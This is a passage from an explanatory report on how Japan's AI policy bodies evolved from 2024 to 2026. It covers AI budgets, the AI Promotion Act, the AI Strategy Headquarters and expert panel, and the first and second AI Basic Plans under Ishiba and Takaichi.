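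The regular AI budget grew from ¥117.6 billion in fiscal 2024 to ¥196.9 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's summary. Of the fiscal 2025 budget, ¥178 billion was for innovation, ¥600 million for safety and ¥300 million for international work. This split exaggerates the gap between innovation and safety, because officials counted some research on reliable AI as innovation. The innovation category is also very broad and includes ¥10 billion for research on uncrewed combat aircraft.

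Ishiba's cabinet approved the fiscal 2025 budget, but officials had organized it around a strategy that Kishida's cabinet adopted in June 2024. Ministries had submitted their budget requests at the end of August, before Ishiba took office, so he deserves only part of the credit for the increase.

### What the council discussed

The only broad plan for promoting AI that the council considered under Ishiba was the AI part of the Integrated Innovation Strategy 2025, the government's yearly plan for science and technology. Members discussed a draft on 2 June, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *AI Strategy Council* (2025). The council did not discuss the ¥10 trillion plan or the AI budgets as agenda items.

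Kiuchi told members that the strategy would lay the groundwork for the Basic Plan. According to his slides from July 2025, it covers research, computing and data facilities, safety, training, the use of AI, studies of its effects and international cooperation. Its promises included a chief AI officer for every ministry, support for AI in health care and robotics, and more information on how the big technology companies keep their systems safe.

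The government did not publish the draft it gave the council. The minutes of the half-hour session record general approval from one member but no proposed changes to the text. The cabinet adopted the strategy the same month, so the council probably had little effect on it at this stage.

### How much changed under Ishiba

Some of the evidence suggests Ishiba put more weight on promotion than Kishida had. At both sessions he attended, he said he wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and deploy AI. He promised several years of funding, and at the June session members discussed industry and jobs at length.

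But the goal of making Japan the world's most "AI-friendly" country predated Ishiba's government. His digital minister, Masaaki Taira, told the December session that it came from the Liberal Democratic Party's AI project team. The party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) traces the slogan to its first AI white paper, in spring 2023. The party has an interest in presenting its policy as consistent, but Taira's account supports the white paper's.

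Ishiba also kept Kishida's pairing of innovation with responses to risk. On 2 June he described the Act in those terms and told ministers to prepare guidelines for developers and users, as well as plans for robots. The passage of the law explains the council's change of subject between August 2024 and June 2025 more simply than the change of prime minister does, because the council no longer had to discuss whether Japan needed such a law.

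The clearest break in AI spending came after Ishiba left office. According to the Cabinet Office's summary of budget requests, his ministries asked for ¥188.9 billion for fiscal 2026 in the summer of 2025, slightly less than the year before, plus some items without a stated amount. Under his successor, Takaichi, the budget rose to ¥502.7 billion, including ¥387.3 billion for AI models intended for robots and other physical AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. Ishiba had made physical AI a priority in June, and some of this money may have been among the requests without an amount, but Takaichi's government funded it on this scale.

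## The hand-off to the AI Strategy Headquarters

Promoting AI involves most of the Japanese government. The economy ministry pays for chips and computing power, the education ministry funds research, and the Digital Agency runs the AI that officials use. Responsibility for risks is just as scattered. The police handle fraud, the labour ministry handles hiring, and the Agency for Cultural Affairs handles copyright. The council's eight outside experts could point out a problem that neither of two ministries was handling, but they could not make either ministry deal with it.

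Officials said Japan lacked a *shireitō*, literally a control tower, for AI. The committee of ministers above the council dealt with all innovation policy, and there was no ministerial committee devoted to AI and chaired by the prime minister. Kiuchi's slides from July 2025 list a stronger directing function covering the whole field, together with a national strategy, as the first policy direction.

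### From a liaison meeting to a statute

When Ishiba put Kiuchi in charge of the AI bill on 26 December 2024, its outline already provided for a headquarters. Until the Diet passed the bill, the government used a liaison meeting of ministries instead, which first met at 10:40 that morning, ten minutes after the council's session ended.

Kiuchi chaired the liaison meeting, with the digital minister, Taira, as adviser. According to the minutes, the officials came from bodies as different as the Financial Services Agency, the Gender Equality Bureau and the agency that buys Japan's defence equipment. Kiuchi told them that the Cabinet Office would take the lead in planning AI policy and checking the results, but that it needed the ministries' help. He had to ask for that help because the meeting was based only on an agreement among the ministries. Under its charter, they met in private to exchange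 information and coordinate policy, and normally published only a summary.

The AI Promotion Act replaced this arrangement with a firmer one. Chapter III requires the government to have an AI Basic Plan. The Headquarters drafts the plan, and the prime minister submits it to the cabinet for a decision and must then publish it without delay. Changes to the plan follow the same steps.

Chapter IV creates the AI Strategy Headquarters under the Cabinet. The prime minister chairs it, the Chief Cabinet Secretary and a minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and all other ministers are members. The headquarters promotes the plan's implementation, proposes other important measures and coordinates AI policy as a whole.

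| | AI Strategy Council | AI Strategy Headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute of its own; formally an expert meeting on innovation policy | Chapter IV of the AI Promotion Act |
| Members | Eight outside experts, chaired by Matsuo | All cabinet ministers, chaired by the prime minister |
| Powers | To give advice | To coordinate policy, and to request documents, explanations and other cooperation |
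| Main output | The Interim Report, written with the study group | The draft Basic Plan, for the cabinet to adopt, and the guidelines under the Act |

The Headquarters has limited formal power. Under Article 25 of the Act, in the Japanese Law Translation version, it may request cooperation from the heads of ministries, local governments and public corporations, but the Act does not let it give ministries orders or move money between them. Its influence comes from its membership, because ministers cannot easily disown a plan they have adopted in cabinet.

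### Twenty minutes on 12 September 2025

The chapters on the plan and the Headquarters took effect on 1 September 2025. Ishiba announced on 7 September that he would resign. Five days later he chaired the Headquarters' first meeting, starting work on a plan that his successor would have to finish.

The meeting ran from 10:15 to 10:35, according to the Headquarters' minutes. Thirteen ministers spoke, Kiuchi passed on comments from two who were absent, and Ishiba closed the meeting. That left little more than a minute per speaker. Most ministers described their own ministries' work. The agriculture minister mentioned a generative AI system for farming, the health minister mentioned AI that helps doctors read scans, and the defence minister mentioned AI for finding and identifying targets. The Headquarters approved every item that needed a decision as officials had drafted it.

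Seiichiro Murakami, the minister for internal affairs and communications, said people had pointed to military use of AI abroad and to the danger that humans might lose control of it. He wanted the government to study other countries' strategies properly and bring together highly qualified people to think through Japan's own. The minutes record no reply from the other ministers.

Ishiba gave the plan four aims:

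- **Use AI.** Wider use would improve AI systems and encourage more development in Japan. The government should use AI itself and change regulations in advance to make room for it.
- **Create AI.** Japan should be able to develop its own models and physical AI, with the data centres, electricity and networks they need.
- **Make AI more trustworthy.** The government should investigate harm under the Act, write guidelines and take the lead on international rules.
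- **Work alongside AI.** AI would change jobs and industries, so the government should work out which institutions had to change with them.

Kiuchi promised to review the plan at least once a year, whereas the Act's own review clause sets no timetable. However, a new plan cannot add penalties to the Act.

The Headquarters also replaced the liaison meeting that day with an AI Strategy Promotion Meeting. The new meeting has a legal basis in a cabinet order, and the minister for AI strategy chairs it. The Headquarters added several bodies to the membership, including the finance and environment ministries, the Imperial Household Agency and the casino regulator. The finance ministry was probably the most useful addition, because it draws up the budget.

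### The same experts on a new panel

The Act does not provide for outside experts, but Ishiba had promised in June to set up a new panel and had asked the council's members to help with it. The expert panel first met on 19 September 2025. All sixteen members took part, four of them online, and they elected Matsuo as chair.

The official roster confirms that all eight members of the council moved to the panel. Five more came from the study group:

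- Akiko Murakami, head of the AI Safety Institute;
- Naoto Ikegai, a law professor;
- Miho Naganuma of NEC;
- Yuko Harayama, who runs the Tokyo centre of the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum;
- the lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka.

The three newcomers were executives: Ren Ito of the AI developer Sakana AI, Yosuke Okada of ABEJA and Masaya Mori of the advertising group Hakuhodo DY. ABEJA had given evidence to the study group a year earlier.

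Yuka Kakinuma, the study group's consumer adviser, was not on the roster, and nobody from a consumer organisation took her place. Other members still raised some of the concerns she might have. Harayama, for example, wanted the government to protect teenagers before AI did them irreversible harm. The Consumer Affairs Agency also has a seat at the Promotion Meeting, but its official answers to a minister and cannot press the government as an outside adviser can.

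It is unclear whether the government formally abolished the AI Strategy Council. At the panel's first meeting, Kiuchi referred to members "continuing" from the council and the study group, which suggests that he thought the panel had taken over their work. In practice, the council had no separate job left. Some of the officials stayed as well. Koichi Hamano, who headed the Cabinet Office's science and innovation secretariat, attended the liaison meeting in December 2024 and the first meetings of both the Headquarters and the panel.

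The panel's first meeting lasted an hour and forty minutes, probably longer than the council's three sessions under Ishiba put together. The panel's minutes name the speakers, so readers can tell who argued for what.

Ikegai revived the idea of special treatment for the largest models. He wanted the new guidelines to include a code of conduct for developers of foundation models (general-purpose models on which other products are built) that met certain conditions. The code would not be legally binding, unlike the duties that officials had once considered. Fukuoka suggested that the panel discuss third-party certification of AI, which companies responding to the consultation on the Interim Report had asked the government to avoid. Sadoshima wanted a single platform for licensing creative works to AI developers, similar to JASRAC, the society that collects royalties for Japanese musicians.

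### Ema and the word "trustworthy"

Arisa Ema objected to the wording of the national goal, which was for Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. She proposed adding the word "trustworthy". She argued that Japan had earned other countries' trust by mediating between the American emphasis on innovation and the European emphasis on regulation, and should keep that role.

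She returned to the point at the second meeting, on 4 November. According to the minutes, she said that convenience alone was not enough and that Japan should build a reputation for AI that people could trust. She also disliked *hanten kōsei* ("counter-offensive"), a phrase that ministers and officials used for Japan's effort to catch up, because foreigners might misunderstand it. Harayama objected too, saying that the phrase presented Japan as behind when other countries had begun to study it as a model.

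Ema got part of what she asked for in September. The Cabinet Office's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE BASIC PLAN* (2025) has "Trustworthy AI" in its subtitle and uses the term throughout. The plan also promises a society that respects individual dignity, as she had also asked. But the wording of the goal did not change, and the official translation renders it as "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The Japanese text also still uses *hanten kōsei*, which the translators rendered as "strategic offensive".

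Ema's influence is hard to separate from everyone else's. At the 12 September meeting, trustworthiness was already one of Ishiba's four aims, and the foreign minister used the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". More distinctively, Ema argued that trust could be Japan's selling point, and the plan makes much the same argument.

### The first Basic Plan under Takaichi

Sanae Takaichi became prime minister on 21 October 2025 and appointed Kimi Onoda as minister for AI strategy. On 4 November Onoda told the panel that AI was a pillar of Takaichi's growth strategy and that the government wanted to attract private investment. The approach to the plan otherwise changed little. Officials kept Ishiba's four aims, and the panel's membership stayed the same.

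Much of the November debate concerned numerical targets. Mori wanted ambitious ones, such as making 90 per cent of working documents readable by AI within two years. Ema feared that a target for AI use would lead offices to adopt it for show, and preferred to count useful examples that others could copy. The lawyer Atsushi Okada warned that numerical targets could draw resources away from anything harder to measure. A simple usage target would also have included people who had tried AI only once.

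The public had one week, from 21 to 27 November, to comment on the outlines of the plan and the guidelines. Minutes of the panel's December meeting record 603 comments on the plan and 352 on the guidelines, far fewer than the draft Interim Report received in four weeks. Comments on the guidelines mostly concerned false information and intellectual property. Officials then allowed another week for comments on the full text of the guidelines.

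On 19 December the Headquarters approved the draft plan and the guidelines without changes, in a meeting that lasted ten minutes according to the official record. The cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December. Its three principles are to promote innovation while reducing risk, to respond quickly to change, and to combine domestic and foreign policy.

The more practical part of the plan lists measures and the ministries responsible for each. When several ministries share a measure, the plan names one as the coordinator. For instance, the Digital Agency leads on generative AI in central government, and the communications ministry leads on AI in local government. If a shared measure makes no progress, the Headquarters at least knows which ministry to ask. The Cabinet Office often has to check its own work because it coordinates many of the measures.

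The plan covers risks including hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact), discrimination, excessive dependence and cyberattacks. The list of risks in its opening chapter does not include loss of human control, which Murakami had raised in September. The government promised to roughly double the staff of the AI Safety Institute immediately and to use Britain's AI Security Institute as a benchmark.

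The guidelines under Article 13 address research bodies, businesses and the public. In November, Okada thought the draft focused too much on developers, even though companies that provide or use AI also need to be open and careful. Yamaguchi found the advice to ordinary citizens too much like orders. Naganuma welcomed the elements from the Hiroshima reporting framework, since international companies would rather not comply with a separate Japanese standard.

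Ikegai asked at two meetings how the government would know whether anyone followed the guidelines. He wanted continuous monitoring and regular talks with the most influential companies. Without such measures, the government may learn that a company has ignored the guidelines only after someone is harmed.

### The 2026 revision

Takaichi ordered a revision before the cabinet had adopted the first plan. On 19 December she told Onoda to expand it by summer 2026 with a roadmap for public and private investment, including investment targets, regulatory reform, training and a data strategy. The panel's working groups began meeting in February.

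They found it difficult to put a number on investment. One participant pointed out that nobody had calculated how much more Japan needed to invest, and proposed working backwards from the productivity gains that companies could expect. In a Cabinet Office paper from April 2026, the working group on industry chose to concentrate on physical AI and "vertical AI", or systems built for a particular industry or task. It left the figures until the government's growth strategy council had discussed them. Cabinet Office slides from July contain a forecast that AI-related investment, such as in data centres, will rise from ¥0.4 trillion in 2024 to ¥1.2 trillion in 2029.

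The working groups also returned to the question of who should direct AI policy. Kawahara had told the panel in December that, in addition to a control tower, the government needed its own specialist organisation to monitor AI, compare Japan with other countries and act as a think tank. Akiko Murakami disagreed because she thought Japan had too few qualified people to staff another body. She said it should give her institute a clearer role and help existing ministries cooperate.

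The April paper was closer to her view. The Headquarters would track technology and incidents, set the general direction and prompt ministries to review their own rules, with technical support from the AI Safety Institute. The reviews would still be voluntary, which avoids quarrels over who controls what, but a ministry that sees no problem with its rules has little reason to change them.

In July the Cabinet Office published *Japan’s Second ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE BASIC PLAN* (2026), promising a stronger secretariat for the Headquarters and a new council of industry, universities and government to follow developments in AI. The plan keeps the four aims and adds a principle of trial and error. Its main new concern is agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves. The government wanted organisations to rebuild their work around agentic AI, but warned that these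 systems could launch cyberattacks on their own and make it harder to tell who was responsible for a decision.

By then 180,000 government employees were using AI through Gennai. Yet by the plan's own account, Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in AI use and private investment by 2025.

As of late 2026, the July plan still appears to be in force. All eight of the council's former members attended at least one of the panel's meetings in April and June 2026. But the Headquarters is no longer the only central body with a broad remit for AI. On 7 July the government decided to turn a Kishida-era council on digital and fiscal reform into one that would overhaul the legal framework for AI, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (2026). The Headquarters had claimed much of that work in April, so the two bodies will have to agree on which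 directs it.
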